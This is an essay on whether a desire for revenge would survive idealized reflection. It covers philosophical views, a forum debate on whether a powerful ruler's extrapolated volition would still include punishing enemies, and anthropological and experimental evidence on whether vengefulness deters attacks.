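Parfit's story of a man with "future Tuesday indifference" contains a similar conflict. The man cares about pleasure and pain on every day except future Tuesdays. On one reading, he starts to care about Tuesday's pain at midnight, when Tuesday stops being in the future. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports the philosopher Sharon Street's observation that such a man would be at war with himself. On Monday he would plot to ensure that an agonizing operation went ahead the next day, and on Tuesday he would regret it. A victim who resolves to retaliate without wanting to is divided in the same way, except that the change comes with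 the attack instead of at midnight.

MacIntosh's defender isn't divided, because she judges any further change in her preferences by the ones she has now. She now most wants to retaliate if attacked, and changing back would stop her from doing so. She would change again only if that served her new preference. MacIntosh imagines a protector who worries about her character and won't let her retaliate, but who will retaliate for her if she becomes a pacifist. She should then become a pacifist, because that is how she can get the retaliation she wants.

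She would also hold back if she had come to value retaliation because of a false belief. MacIntosh follows Hume in thinking that a desire based on a belief should disappear when the belief turns out to be false. So if the adviser tells the ruler that his rivals were ready to die and no threat could have stopped them, a ruler with MacIntosh's kind of preference would let them go. If the threat could have stopped them but failed through bad luck, nothing the adviser said could change the ruler's mind.

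The argument works only for someone who comes to value retaliation before the attack. Suppose the ruler wants as little harm as possible and first considers whether to value retaliation when his rivals are already in prison. A desire to punish them would now prevent nothing, so he has no reason to acquire it. Had he considered the question a year before the plot, he might have acquired the desire and kept it. Two rulers with the same original values and equally good reasoning could therefore end up wanting opposite things because they reflected at different times. This makes it harder to maintain that idealization reveals what a person really values.

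The argument applies to aggressors as well as victims. A gangster's threats may bring in more money if he really wants to burn the shops of people who refuse to pay. If so, he has the same kind of reason to start wanting to.

### Bad faith

Many people will suspect the defender of bad faith, since she came to value retaliation because valuing it was useful, not because she found anything good in it. MacIntosh answers that this charge depends on a standard that keeps its authority however her situation changes, and he argues that no such standard can exist.

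Suppose she must always act to reduce harm and must never intend, even conditionally, to add to it. Then she must take the pill, because it would make the least harmful outcome more likely, but she must also refuse it, because it would leave her intending to retaliate. MacIntosh thinks a true theory can't contain this contradiction. He constructs similar cases for other aims, including obedience to moral law, and concludes that there is no aim a rational person must always keep.

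The contradiction depends on the extra assumption that any act that produces an irrational intention is itself irrational. Lewis and Parfit reject this. They think it can be rational to make oneself irrational, so they don't have to require and forbid the same act. On their view, the defender still cannot both avoid an attack and remain rational throughout. But this is a dilemma, not a contradiction, and MacIntosh acknowledges that many philosophers accept unresolvable moral dilemmas.

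MacIntosh also argues that someone can have reason to give up a preference in order to satisfy it, odd as that may seem. He considers a donor who will give you something you badly want, but only if you come to want very much not to have it. You would get the thing but no longer be pleased to have it. He replies that people often want things they won't be there to enjoy, as when they make a will so that their families inherit their money. You would therefore have reason to accept the donor's terms if you only wanted to own the thing, but not if you wanted to enjoy it. The defender is in an easier position, because after the change she still likes best the outcome in which nobody attacks.

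### Whether anyone could change at will

Most people can't acquire a desire just because it would be useful. If they could, Kavka's toxin puzzle would be easy, because they would start wanting to drink the toxin, form the intention and collect the million dollars.

MacIntosh accepts that some people would need a hypnotist or a pill to change their desires, but he thinks a fully rational person would not. She comes to want to do something when she sees that it will get her something else she wants, and she changes her beliefs when she sees new evidence. In the same way, her desires would change when she saw that having different ones would better serve those she already had. In his view, people who can't change their desires this way are less than fully rational, and their lives will probably go worse.

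MacIntosh's comparisons don't support him well. Someone who wants to run to catch a train stops wanting to run when she learns that it has left, but the desire to retaliate has to survive learning that deterrence has failed. Beliefs respond to evidence for their truth, not to rewards for holding them. MacIntosh can reply that desires, unlike beliefs, are neither true nor false, but then the way evidence changes beliefs gives no reason to expect usefulness to change desires.

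For real people, it matters more how completely the pill would change them. A person who took it would probably still have friends, moral convictions and a dislike of cruelty, and these could all give her reasons to regret what she now wanted.

### Lewis on implanted desires and loyalty

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis objects that retaliating would satisfy an agent's implanted desire but not her desires taken as a whole. MacIntosh replies that she must revise the whole set, so that after an attack she prefers retaliating to everything else. This answers Lewis, but it makes the agent less like a human being. It also makes the change riskier, because nothing she still cares about could restrain her if retaliation turned out to be far more destructive than she expected.

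Lewis's own view of vengefulness suggests a different answer. He thought that for people like us it is part of "a package deal" with love of country and solidarity with one's countrymen. He was inclined to think that real love of one's country involves some readiness to treat its enemies as one's own, and therefore some readiness to harm them. Lewis could not bring himself to reproach an Afghan patriot who wanted to avenge his people.

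If he is right, the desire for revenge can fit with a person's other values. A woman whose brother died in the attack may want revenge because she loved him, and this desire may fit well with her grief and her loyalty to her family. Retaliating could then serve her desires as a whole, so Lewis's objection to implanted desires would not apply to her. On reflection, she might also refuse to give up the desire if she thought that doing so would require loving her brother less.

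But the package doesn't include everything she needs. A readiness to fight enemies while they are dangerous is already a disposition to harm them, and a person can have it without wanting them to suffer after they have lost. Lewis was also more confident that loyalty and vengefulness are inseparable in human psychology than that they are inseparable by definition. Under Yudkowsky's CEV, people might have more power to change themselves than they do now, and a woman with that power might be able to give up the hatred and keep all her love for her brother.

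Lewis's sympathy had a firm limit. He thought loyalty did not excuse massive nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union, because most of the people killed would have been what he called the enemy's victims, who obeyed their government out of fear. By this standard, a ruler's revenge on the men who plotted against him is at least aimed at the right people, but revenge on their children or conscripts is not. The loyalty also has to be real, so a ruler who hates his rivals only because they threatened his power can't defend that hatred as part of his love for his people.

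### People who were vindictive all along

MacIntosh's defender starts out wanting less harm and has to acquire her desire for revenge. Some people, though, have wanted their enemies to suffer for as long as they can remember, and may regard this desire as part of who they are. They don't need a pill to acquire it, and they didn't adopt it because it was useful. On reflection, they would have to give it up only if it rested on an error or conflicted with something they cared about more.

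The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an extreme case, an ideally coherent Caligula who values the suffering of others but makes no mistakes of logic or fact, and whose values fit together perfectly. Street discussed him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), along with Parfit's hedonist and others she called ideally coherent eccentrics. She argued that such people are possible and that their strange values give them real reasons to act, so a Caligula with the values Gibbard describes would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

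Street's conclusion follows from her general view, Humean constructivism, which holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values together with the ordinary facts. People share many reasons because they share a human nature and similar circumstances, but nothing guarantees that every possible person would share them. Street separates moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. So when she says that Caligula has reason to torture, she doesn't mean that torture is morally acceptable, and everyone else can have excellent reasons to lock him up.

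The coherent avenger is less extreme than Caligula, who doesn't mind who suffers. The avenger is also easier to correct in one way, because he wants particular people to suffer for what they did and so has to be right about who they are, what they did and whether they meant to do it. If he is right about all this, and revenge matters more to him than the money, guards and peace of mind he loses by it, Street's view implies that he has reason to continue.

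A real ruler's values are unlikely to be so orderly. He may want his rivals to suffer but also want his daughter to admire him, and she may be horrified by the prison. He may think that mercy is a sign of strength, or that God forbids cruelty. Reflection would then force him to choose, and Street's view doesn't determine which value he would give up. The Caligula example shows that a coherent person could go on wanting revenge, but it doesn't show that many vindictive people would.

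### Reasons that would apply to him anyway

Other philosophers think that some reasons bind every rational agent, whatever he wants. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard argue that simply reasoning about how to act commits a person to the categorical imperative, which requires him to act only on principles that he could will everyone to follow. If they are right, a coherent Caligula is impossible, because he must have made a mistake that perfect reasoning would correct.

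Moral realists think Caligula's values could be perfectly consistent and still be mistaken, as a consistent set of beliefs about the planets can be. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017), who defends an alternative to realism, explains that for realists a moral truth, like the fact that the earth goes round the sun, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels.

| View | Gibbard's Caligula | An idealized avenger who wants revenge for its own sake |
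|---|---|---|
| MacIntosh | Possible, and not irrational merely because of what he wants | Keeps the desire unless giving it up would serve his present aims better |
| Street | Possible, with reason to torture | Keeps the desire if it survives comparison with his other values |
| Kantian | Impossible | Gives up any revenge that breaks the moral law |
| Moral realist | Possible but mistaken | Has reason to stop if revenge is wrong, but may not be moved to |

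Realism doesn't settle what the avenger would do. If retributivists are right that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, full information could strengthen his resolve. If he should stop, he has to discover this and care about it. MacIntosh points out that a fact can move only someone disposed to be moved by it. An avenger could learn that his revenge was wrong and carry on. Some realists would say that he hadn't fully understood what he had learned, but this would make responsiveness to moral facts part of idealization. A ruler who doesn't already want to be moral could object that this replaces his values with someone else's.

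Street's main argument against realism is that evolution shaped our values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, so if moral truths are independent of all our attitudes, our values would match them only by luck. For example, the desire for revenge was useful to our ancestors, but that doesn't show that enemies deserve to suffer. Evolution also shaped sympathy, however, so the same doubt applies to the ruler's feeling that he ought to let his prisoners go. Critics reply that Street treats all possible moral systems as equally likely to be true, when we have no reason to think a morality of torture is as likely as one of kindness.

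Realists also appeal to the widespread conviction that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong whatever the torturer thinks. Hopster cites experiments suggesting that people are less consistent about such matters than realists assume. In one, by Wright and colleagues, participants treated the question of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as having an objective answer in 60 to 85 per cent of cases. For abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, the figure was 15 per cent, though most classed it as a moral issue. Revenge on a guilty enemy is much more disputed than the torture of innocents, so common opinion gives realists less support in the ruler's case than in Caligula's.

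Street has since looked for something that could move people with very different values. *Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”*, a report in the college newspaper The Bates Student, describes a talk in which she drew on Eastern meditative traditions that emphasize how thin the separation is between oneself and others. She offered this as an alternative to belief in objective values. If careful attention does reveal so little separation, a ruler who saw it might find it hard to want his prisoners' pain while avoiding his own. But if he is proud of his hatred, he might refuse to look that carefully.

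## Whether the idealized values of a vindictive ruler would still include punishing enemies

On Street's view, an avenger keeps his desire for revenge if it fits with everything else he values. How often that would happen in real people is a psychological question. In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, gave a hopeful answer in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He chose Putin as an example of a ruler widely regarded as evil, and agreed that Putin has done terrible things. But he thought that if Putin were safe and as wise and well informed as he liked, he would probably want a world full of happy people.

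Habryka was only comparing Putin's idealized values with an empty universe, or with one shaped by the values of an animal or a present-day AI. He allowed that Putin might torture his enemies forever, but argued that this would be a small part of what Putin did with his power.

Many readers disagreed. Some had a darker view of such rulers, some doubted that idealization would work on them, and some thought that even a little torture would outweigh a great deal of good.

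### Cruelty and the need to keep power

Habryka thinks much of the cruelty of dictators comes from what they must do to keep power. A ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and keep everyone else down, whatever he would like to do. He may love being admired, but his admirers don't have to suffer for that, so he could stop being cruel once he had nothing to fear.

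Habryka argues that the climb to power selects mainly for competence, not cruelty, and that people exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are while trusting their own. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, and that there is a 3 per cent chance Putin actively wants people tortured.

He doesn't rely on moral realism. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values very different from ours, however wise they become. But dictators have friends, love some of the people around them and share most people's sense of beauty, and he expects these attachments to survive reflection.

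Thane Ruthenis, replying to Habryka, thought plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorizing someone gives a different pleasure from being admired. A ruler who enjoyed terrorizing people wouldn't stop once he was safe. Another commenter, apparently Kaj Sotala, added that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal once nobody could check them. This counts against Habryka's view, but not decisively, because a dictator without formal checks still has to fear a coup. A third commenter thought Stalin's paranoia protected him from coups, so his skill at keeping power could not be separated from his cruelty.

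We can't answer this question from history, because no ruler has been as safe as the one in Habryka's thought experiment. One participant in the wider debate considered hereditary monarchs who had faced little pressure, and judged that about half had ruled fairly well while nobles had controlled the rest. Another pointed out that people like stories about good kings and bad advisers, whether or not they are true.

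Guesses about how many people are cruel at heart differ enormously, and the ones given here are not based on measurements. In a May 2026 post replying to Habryka, a critic supposed that between 5 and 50 per cent of people value suffering for its own sake, and would still do so if they had godlike knowledge and power. One reader of that post guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure, and perhaps 10 per cent of those who reach the highest positions.

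The critic also expected cruel people to be over-represented among rulers, because an ambitious person often has to choose between hurting someone and missing an opportunity. But this shows only that rulers are willing to hurt people, not that they like it. Another reader compared this to baseball, where players have to run but those who love running have no advantage. A politician who spends money and favours on tormenting beaten opponents has less left for the next contest.

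Habryka is also suspicious of research on psychopathy, because he thinks people badly want to find categorically evil individuals. He expects psychopathy to be a matter of degree and doubts that anyone has no concern at all for any other person. Steven Byrnes replied that feelings toward another person can range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in that person's pain, so differences of degree are no reason for optimism. Byrnes is right, and the same man can feel compassion for one person and pleasure in another's pain. We can therefore infer little about what a ruler wants for his rivals from his love for his daughter.

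### Punishment as part of a just world

Revenge might also survive as part of the ruler's idea of justice. Ruthenis gave the example of a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. Habryka thought hardly anyone in power would keep such a belief after learning everything there is to know. Ruthenis replied that hell may have become part of the zealot's own picture of a just world, rather than something he wants because God wants it, so he could lose his faith and still want sinners to burn.

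The ruler's hatred of traitors could develop in the same way. Perhaps he first punished them because treason was dangerous, and after twenty years it just seems wrong to him that traitors should live comfortably. Another of Habryka's critics thought that many people adopt ruthlessness as a means and later come to defend it for its own sake.

Habryka expects reflection to reduce the influence of such accidents, because people get bored, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and try not to give weight to what happened to them by chance. But consistency gives the ruler much less reason to give up a personal grudge than a belief about justice. He might remember that he betrayed his own predecessor. If he thinks all traitors deserve to suffer, he has to include himself or give up the principle. But he could also admit that he only minds being betrayed himself, and go on punishing his rivals.

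### A hatred that controls its own reflection

The commenter who appears to be Sotala described a man who hates someone called Bob so obsessively that any thought of Bob enrages him. Each new torment gives the man momentary relief but doesn't reduce his anger, so no amount of suffering is enough and he keeps looking for ways to hurt Bob more.

Habryka replied that this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. The commenter agreed that some people would be glad to lose such a hatred, and that something like therapy could free them from it. But others, in the commenter's view, see the hatred as part of who they are. A man like this realizes, correctly, that if he stopped hating Bob, Bob would suffer less, so he makes sure that his reflection can't weaken the hatred.

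Like MacIntosh's defender, the vindictive ruler judges any change in his desires by the desires he already has. Habryka's reply therefore works for a man who would rather not hate Bob, but not for one who is glad to hate him.

A more hopeful commenter thought a lot of anger and malice comes from feeling unsafe, or from feeling less worthy when someone else does well. If that is true of the ruler, his hatred may fade once he feels safe, before he has to decide whether to keep it. He could protect it only if he had anticipated this.

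### Knowledge first or self-control first

The critic of May 2026 thought the result could depend on the order in which a ruler gained his new powers. Suppose Hitler gained perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge came first, he might learn that the Jews had not caused what he blamed them for, and give up his antisemitism in embarrassment. If the control came first, he might make his Nazi ideals permanent because he worried that his values would drift, and then nothing he learned afterwards would change them.

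Several readers objected that a ruler who makes sure that knowing more won't change his values hasn't been through idealization. One of them added that learning something already changes a person. A ruler who wants to keep his values exactly as they are has to avoid learning anything that bears on them.

Another reader argued that Hitler would be making a mistake by his own standards if he made his hatred of the Jews permanent. If he hated them because he thought they were doing harm, the hatred served some further aim, and making it permanent could only get in the way of that aim. This is good advice for someone who knows which of his desires are only means to something else he wants, but Hitler would be deciding before he knew enough to tell. He could easily mistake a hatred based on false beliefs for one of his deepest values.

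Arbital gives a milder example of what self-knowledge might do. A man wants the law to ban green shoes and believes his motives are good. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind. The extra self-control that CEV would give people is more of a problem, because it isn't clear which part of a person should be in control. In the ruler's case, it might be the part that hates his rivals or the part that is ashamed of hating them.

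It seems safer for a person to gain knowledge before gaining control over how his mind works, but the two are hard to separate. As the critic noted, someone who learned every fact but kept his old biases would probably find support for what he already believed. He would have to become more rational first, which already requires changing how his mind works.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) uses "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. One reader took this to mean that the AI should consider every possible sequence of learning and self-modification. On that reading, a ruler who would forgive his rivals after some sequences and punish them after others has no definite extrapolated wish about them. The reader thought the paper left open how much weight each sequence should get.

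An older answer to worries about order is that a well-informed person would know that the order of arguments can influence him. Most people don't want their values to depend on order, the answer goes, so they would keep thinking until they reached values that no reordering would change. This may be true of most people, but it assumes that they mind being influenced in this way. A ruler who learned that he would have forgiven his rivals if he had heard the arguments in a different order might be glad he heard them in the order he did.

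People can also protect their values without freezing them. One reader of the May post said he would want a safeguard against becoming someone his present self would find abhorrent. If his future self began filling the universe with torture chambers, for example, his mind would return to its present state and he would think again. His future self could remove the safeguard, but only by convincing his present self. A vindictive ruler could use the same safeguard against becoming merciful. This would slow a change of heart but not rule it out, since the merciful version of him could still try to convince his present self.

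By Yudkowsky's definition, a ruler who shuts out knowledge hasn't been idealized. But the definition also includes being more the person one wishes to be, and the ruler may wish to be a man who never forgives. The first part of the definition requires him to hear every argument for mercy, but the second seems to let him guard against being persuaded. Somebody has to decide which part takes priority, and that decision could affect the outcome more than anything about the ruler himself. A commenter similarly complained to Habryka that we can't say whose CEV is good until we have an exact procedure for working it out.

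### Whether he would reflect at all

Zach Stein-Perlman raised the more practical doubt that Putin might never reflect on anything important, even if he controlled an extremely capable AI that did what he wanted. People don't like changing their minds, and Putin might ignore an AI that contradicted his convictions or implied that he was a bad man. Stein-Perlman said he had no strong view on whether this was true.

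Habryka found it hard to imagine that Putin would still want to punish his enemies after enough reflection. He argued that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, probably doesn't want to die, and could spend centuries reflecting if he liked. Habryka thought that anyone who stayed the same for that long would have to be trying to. But another commenter pointed out that a ruler could become far more intelligent without ever examining his values. He might even lock them in, because that would be rational by his current values.

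This reply is strong because a ruler has obvious uses for better forecasts, medicine and memory, but not for doubts about whether his enemies deserve their punishment. Habryka's argument from time is stronger if reflection on values tends to happen by accident, for example through boredom or a conversation with someone the ruler loves.

Habryka was describing a ruler with a powerful AI that would keep him from stupid mistakes, and he conceded that most of the ways such a man might actually gain power would go worse. Stein-Perlman's doubt is therefore mainly about what a ruler would do, and it leaves open what he would want if he did think everything through.

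### Malevolence and fanaticism

David Althaus, who writes about long-term risks from cruel and fanatical people, thinks some values would survive full reflection. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he identifies malevolence, which includes sadism and spitefulness, and ideological fanaticism. Fanatical ideologies forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil, so believers have a reason to refuse the reflection that might change their minds. Malevolence resists change only in people who endorse it. Althaus says some people with malevolent traits would remove them if they could, while others see empathy as a weakness.

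He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who argued that some people want to do very nasty things and would still want to "even if they knew more". Karnofsky imagines someone who builds an AI to promote his religion and doesn't want the AI to question or improve that religion. Althaus adds in a later comment that a fanatic might regard giving up his beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and use the AI to make the world fit them instead.

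Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 1,084 people for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They counted those who gave all three of these answers: that we should create hell if it didn't exist, so that evil people would suffer extremely for ever; that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever"; and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan did so, compared with between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

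These figures are surprisingly high for such an extreme view. Althaus explains that the researchers began with 2,980 people and excluded those who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or gave inconsistent answers. He concedes that online surveys are notoriously unreliable, especially on questions this abstract. The survey suggests that many people start with a wish for endless punishment, but it didn't measure how many would keep that wish after years of reflection with all the facts.

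Habryka strongly dislikes this line of work. He objects that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain of everything and can't be corrected, yet counts hundreds of millions of people as fanatics. He thinks most people who behave fanatically do so because those around them do, and become much milder when their company changes. One defender replied that the extreme description was meant only for the most ardent fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* does treat fanaticism as a matter of degree, and says many fanatics can eventually reform.

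Habryka is probably right about most followers, whose friends may leave the movement or start to argue with them. But a ruler can choose his own company, and with a powerful enough AI he could do so for as long as he liked. He might therefore never face the social pressure that softens most fanatics.

If the fanatic can't be persuaded, others could try offering him something else he wants, but Althaus expects fanatics to refuse to trade or compromise because they would see it as a betrayal. A purely selfish man who cares only about his own comfort has no reason to refuse to free his prisoners if he is offered enough in return. A ruler who wanted revenge but wasn't fanatical about it might also accept a deal.

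### Combining many people's wishes

Even if CEV covers all of humanity, a few vindictive people might still do harm, because someone who wants others to suffer isn't content to be left alone. The critic of May 2026 thought they would do little harm in so large a group, since good people would choose what was good for everyone and selfish people wouldn't object as long as they were left alone.

Thomas Cederborg showed that bargaining can give such people influence far out of proportion to their numbers. In one version of CEV, each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. If they can't agree, one delegate, picked at random, decides everything. Suppose one of a hundred delegates sincerely wants to torture all the others. Each of the others gets 1 if an ordinary delegate decides and −1,000 if the torturer does. If the talks fail,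 each of them can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, compared with 1 if the torturer weren't there. They would therefore accept any agreement that left them better off than −9, even one that let him hurt all of them, though less severely.

The vindictive delegate gains this influence over the others only because he wants to hurt them. An ordinary delegate would not want to torture anyone if chance put him in charge, so the others have no reason to fear him.

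In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that any AI designed to do what a group wants will have some form of this problem, not just this version of CEV. He points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the danger comes from succeeding at the wrong aim, so whoever caused it would probably be a capable and careful team. But he expects such a team to listen once someone has explained the problem.

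### How much harm would outweigh the good

Habryka thinks that even a ruler who kept his hatred would do limited harm, because hatred of particular people doesn't grow with his resources. He could torture thousands of enemies forever and still have almost the whole universe left for other purposes. Habryka expects him to fill the rest with people who live well. To do more harm, the ruler would have to create new victims, such as trillions of copies of an enemy. He would gain nothing from this unless he thought that hurting a copy was a way of hurting the original.

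This argument is about the total amount of good and harm, and it doesn't help Bob. Even if it is correct, the ruler's idealized values might still include punishing his enemies.

Habryka's argument also depends on what kind of wish to make others suffer survives reflection. The commenter who appears to be Sotala thought an obsessive hater wouldn't stop to consider whether a copy of Bob was really Bob. Once the original was suffering as much as anyone can, making copies would be the only way left for the hater to feel that he was hurting Bob more. Someone who believed that all wrongdoers should suffer would have more people to punish as the population grew. Someone who valued others' suffering for its own sake could use up any amount of resources, and Habryka agreed that his argument is much weaker against such a person.

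Ruthenis raised the further possibility that a selfish ruler might not bother to create a vast civilization, and might use most of his resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court of people at his mercy. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe. But wanting grandchildren doesn't obviously mean wanting trillions of descendants. Another commenter complained that Habryka assumed without much argument that people's kind wishes would grow with their resources while their cruel ones wouldn't.

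How much this matters depends on *N*, the number of good lives needed to make up for one life of torture. The populations below are invented, and everyone who isn't a victim lives well.

| What the ruler wants | Victims | People living well | Good outweighs harm if *N* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand personal enemies to suffer | 1,000 | About 1 trillion | About 1 billion |
| The worst 1 per cent of people to suffer | 10 billion | 990 billion | 99 |
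| A small court to terrorize | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| As much suffering as happiness | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 |

If the ruler has only personal enemies, Habryka's conclusion holds for almost any value of *N*. If he believes in punishing wrongdoers everywhere, someone who counts one life of torture as heavily as a thousand good lives would prefer an empty universe. Habryka and Ruthenis both offered personal guesses about Putin. Habryka was more than 90 per cent confident that cruelty wouldn't spoil the result, while Ruthenis, who thought the bad possibilities were very bad, expected a future under Putin to be worse than extinction.

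Habryka also suggested that a ruler's victims might not suffer at all. Someone who only wants meat doesn't need a cow that can feel pain, and a ruler who only wants admirers, or opponents to humiliate, may not need them to have real feelings. A commenter went further and proposed that a sadist wants the feeling of power, which he could have without any victim. Habryka rejected this, because one could say the same of every desire. The commenter then distinguished things people want only as long as they enjoy them, such as watching a film, from things they want even when they don't, such as looking after a child.

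A ruler who wants revenge for the pleasure of it might accept a convincing imitation, but no imitation would satisfy someone like the parent Rosebury describes, who wants revenge but takes no pleasure in it.

For some people, no value of *N* is high enough. One commenter told Habryka that he would rather have no future than create a paradise in which a single person is tortured for as long as physics allows. He was less sure about a paradise for people who already exist, because he thought their goals counted in a way that the goals of merely possible people don't.

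Habryka called a similar view confused. He asked a commenter who held it to imagine a wonderful life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most people would accept that life, and Habryka thought its share of torture was probably larger than the share in the world he had described. The commenter replied that the comparison works only if endless torture is no worse than the same amount of pain in separate instants, and if we can add up good and bad across different times and different people. He would not grant any of these assumptions without argument. Adding across people is the most doubtful assumption in Bob's case, because Bob gets only the torture, while the person in Habryka's example also enjoys the rest of the 10,000 years.

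## Whether a readiness for revenge protects the people who have it

The idealized ruler has nothing left to fear, so he can ask whether he wants revenge for its own sake. Most people are less safe, and a vengeful temper may keep attackers away, which gives them a more practical reason to keep it. In the game of attack and retaliation, it deters attacks if enough attackers recognise it and care about the consequences. We can only find out by observation how often real attackers do both.

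### Killers and their children

The best-known field evidence comes from the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon forest in Venezuela and Brazil who had no courts or police. Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) covers 12 villages with 1,394 inhabitants, where violence caused about 30 per cent of deaths among adult men. A Yanomamö man who has killed goes through a purification ritual, and his neighbours generally know about it. Chagnon compared 137 living men who had been through the ritual with 243 who had not. The killers had 4.91 children on average, compared with 1.59 for the others, and about two and a half times as many wives.

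Older men have had more time both to kill and to father children, so age may explain part of the difference. Chagnon compared men of similar ages, although the blog Singing to the Plants (2009) repeats the objection that he ignored the effect of age.

| Age | Killers | Children per killer | Other men | Children per other man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.86 |
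| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 61 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 6.99 | 46 | 4.19 |

These figures suggest that the other men would have had about 3.0 children each if they had been as old as the killers. The killers would then have had about 60 per cent more children, rather than three times as many. Age may also explain some of the remaining difference, because the oldest age group has no upper limit.

The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson, Chagnon's main critic, objected that including headmen inflates the killers' figures. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* notes that 12 of the 13 headmen in the sample had killed, and replies that leaving them out would hide the effect if killing helps a man become headman. The reply is fair, but headmen also have unusually many relatives in the village, who could have helped them gain both the position and their wives.

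The ritual is also an uncertain measure of who has killed. According to *Singing to the Plants*, a man might go through it after shooting an arrow into someone already dead, or because he believed he had killed by magic. In *On Yanomami Warfare* (1990), the anthropologist Bruce Albert was still disputing Chagnon's claim that the status of killer brings reproductive success.

The most serious problem is that Chagnon counted only living men. If four in ten of the men who took up killing had died childless, while all the peaceful men survived, the killers' advantage among men over 40 would disappear. Chagnon doubted that killers died so often. Of 15 recent victims, four were women and nine were men under 30, who in his view were mostly too young to have killed. But he didn't know the victims' histories.

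*Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (Beckerman, Erickson, Yost and colleagues, 2009) covers both dead and living men from a people who may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropology. The researchers interviewed 121 elders, reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors and ranked the men by how many raids they had joined. Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009) reports that the more aggressive warriors had no more wives or children than milder men, and that fewer of their children reached reproductive age.

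Beckerman and his colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge explains the difference between the two peoples. Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani did not stop when the deaths on each side were roughly equal. They sometimes attacked over events in their grandparents' time, and they generally aimed to eliminate the other side. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two men took part in or provoked most of the Waorani raids until others killed them in revenge.

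The Waorani study deals better with survival, but it doesn't show that raiding reduced the number of surviving children. A man whose children had died in raids had more deaths to avenge, so those deaths may have come before his own raiding.

### Children are not the same as safety

Neither comparison directly shows whether revenge deters attacks. A killer might have more children because women's families admire him or because he abducts wives, even if his enemies attack him as often as they attack anyone else. Raiding can also bring wealth, as it seems to among the Nyangatom, herders of East Africa. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham (2014) found that the 11 elders whom others remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children than the other 18. Among 91 younger men, raiding made no clear difference. The raiders were after cattle, and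 a Nyangatom marriage requires more than 30, so the elders' advantage probably came from livestock they had captured in their youth.

Chagnon looked for a deterrent effect. If killers frightened enemies away, they should have lost fewer close relatives to violence than other men, but they had lost about as many. He gives two reasons why this result might hide a real effect. Villages often split, so a killer has relatives in distant places where he can't protect them. And if his reputation protects his village, it also protects the men there who haven't killed.

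If, as the second reason implies, everyone in the village is equally safe, each man would do better to let someone else take revenge. A reputation for revenge might then be worth having for the group but not for the man who risks his life to maintain it, unless he gets something extra, such as status or a wife.

Chagnon's strongest evidence for deterrence is the history of one small Yanomamö village. Raiders killed its headman in January 1965, and for about a year the villagers were too demoralized to retaliate. They took refuge with neighbouring groups, whose men came to see them as cowards, seduced their women and took some by force. The villagers regained their independence only after they began an ambitious series of revenge raids. The Yanomamö say that groups known for swift retaliation suffer fewer attacks.

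One village can't show how often this happens, and the villagers had lost their leader as well as their reputation. The region may also have been unusual. In *History, Explanation, and War among the Yanomami* (2015), Ferguson argues that competition for steel tools from missions had made Chagnon's villages much more violent than most Yanomamö communities. A harmless person is in more danger where raids are common than where they are rare.

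### What threats do in the laboratory

In the field, it is hard to separate a vengeful temper from strength, relatives and luck. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, studied threats in an experiment, starting from a theory of anger. They define a person's frustration as what she expected to get minus the most she can still get, or zero if she can still get as much as she expected. Call her frustration *F* and her proneness to anger *θ*. She then values an outcome at

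her own money − *θ* × *F* × the other player's money.

In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives him $7 and her $13, or grab, which gives him $17 and her $3. If he grabs, she can accept the $3 or punish him, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose she expected him to share. After a grab, the most she can get has fallen from $13 to $3, so *F* is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 to her, and punishing is worth 0, so she punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If she expected him to grab, *F* is 0 and she accepts the $3, however prone to anger she is.

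This explains how words alone could make a threat credible. If she threatens to punish and thinks he believes her, she expects him to share. If he grabs instead, she is more frustrated than if she had said nothing, and so readier to punish. He can foresee this, which gives him a reason to share.

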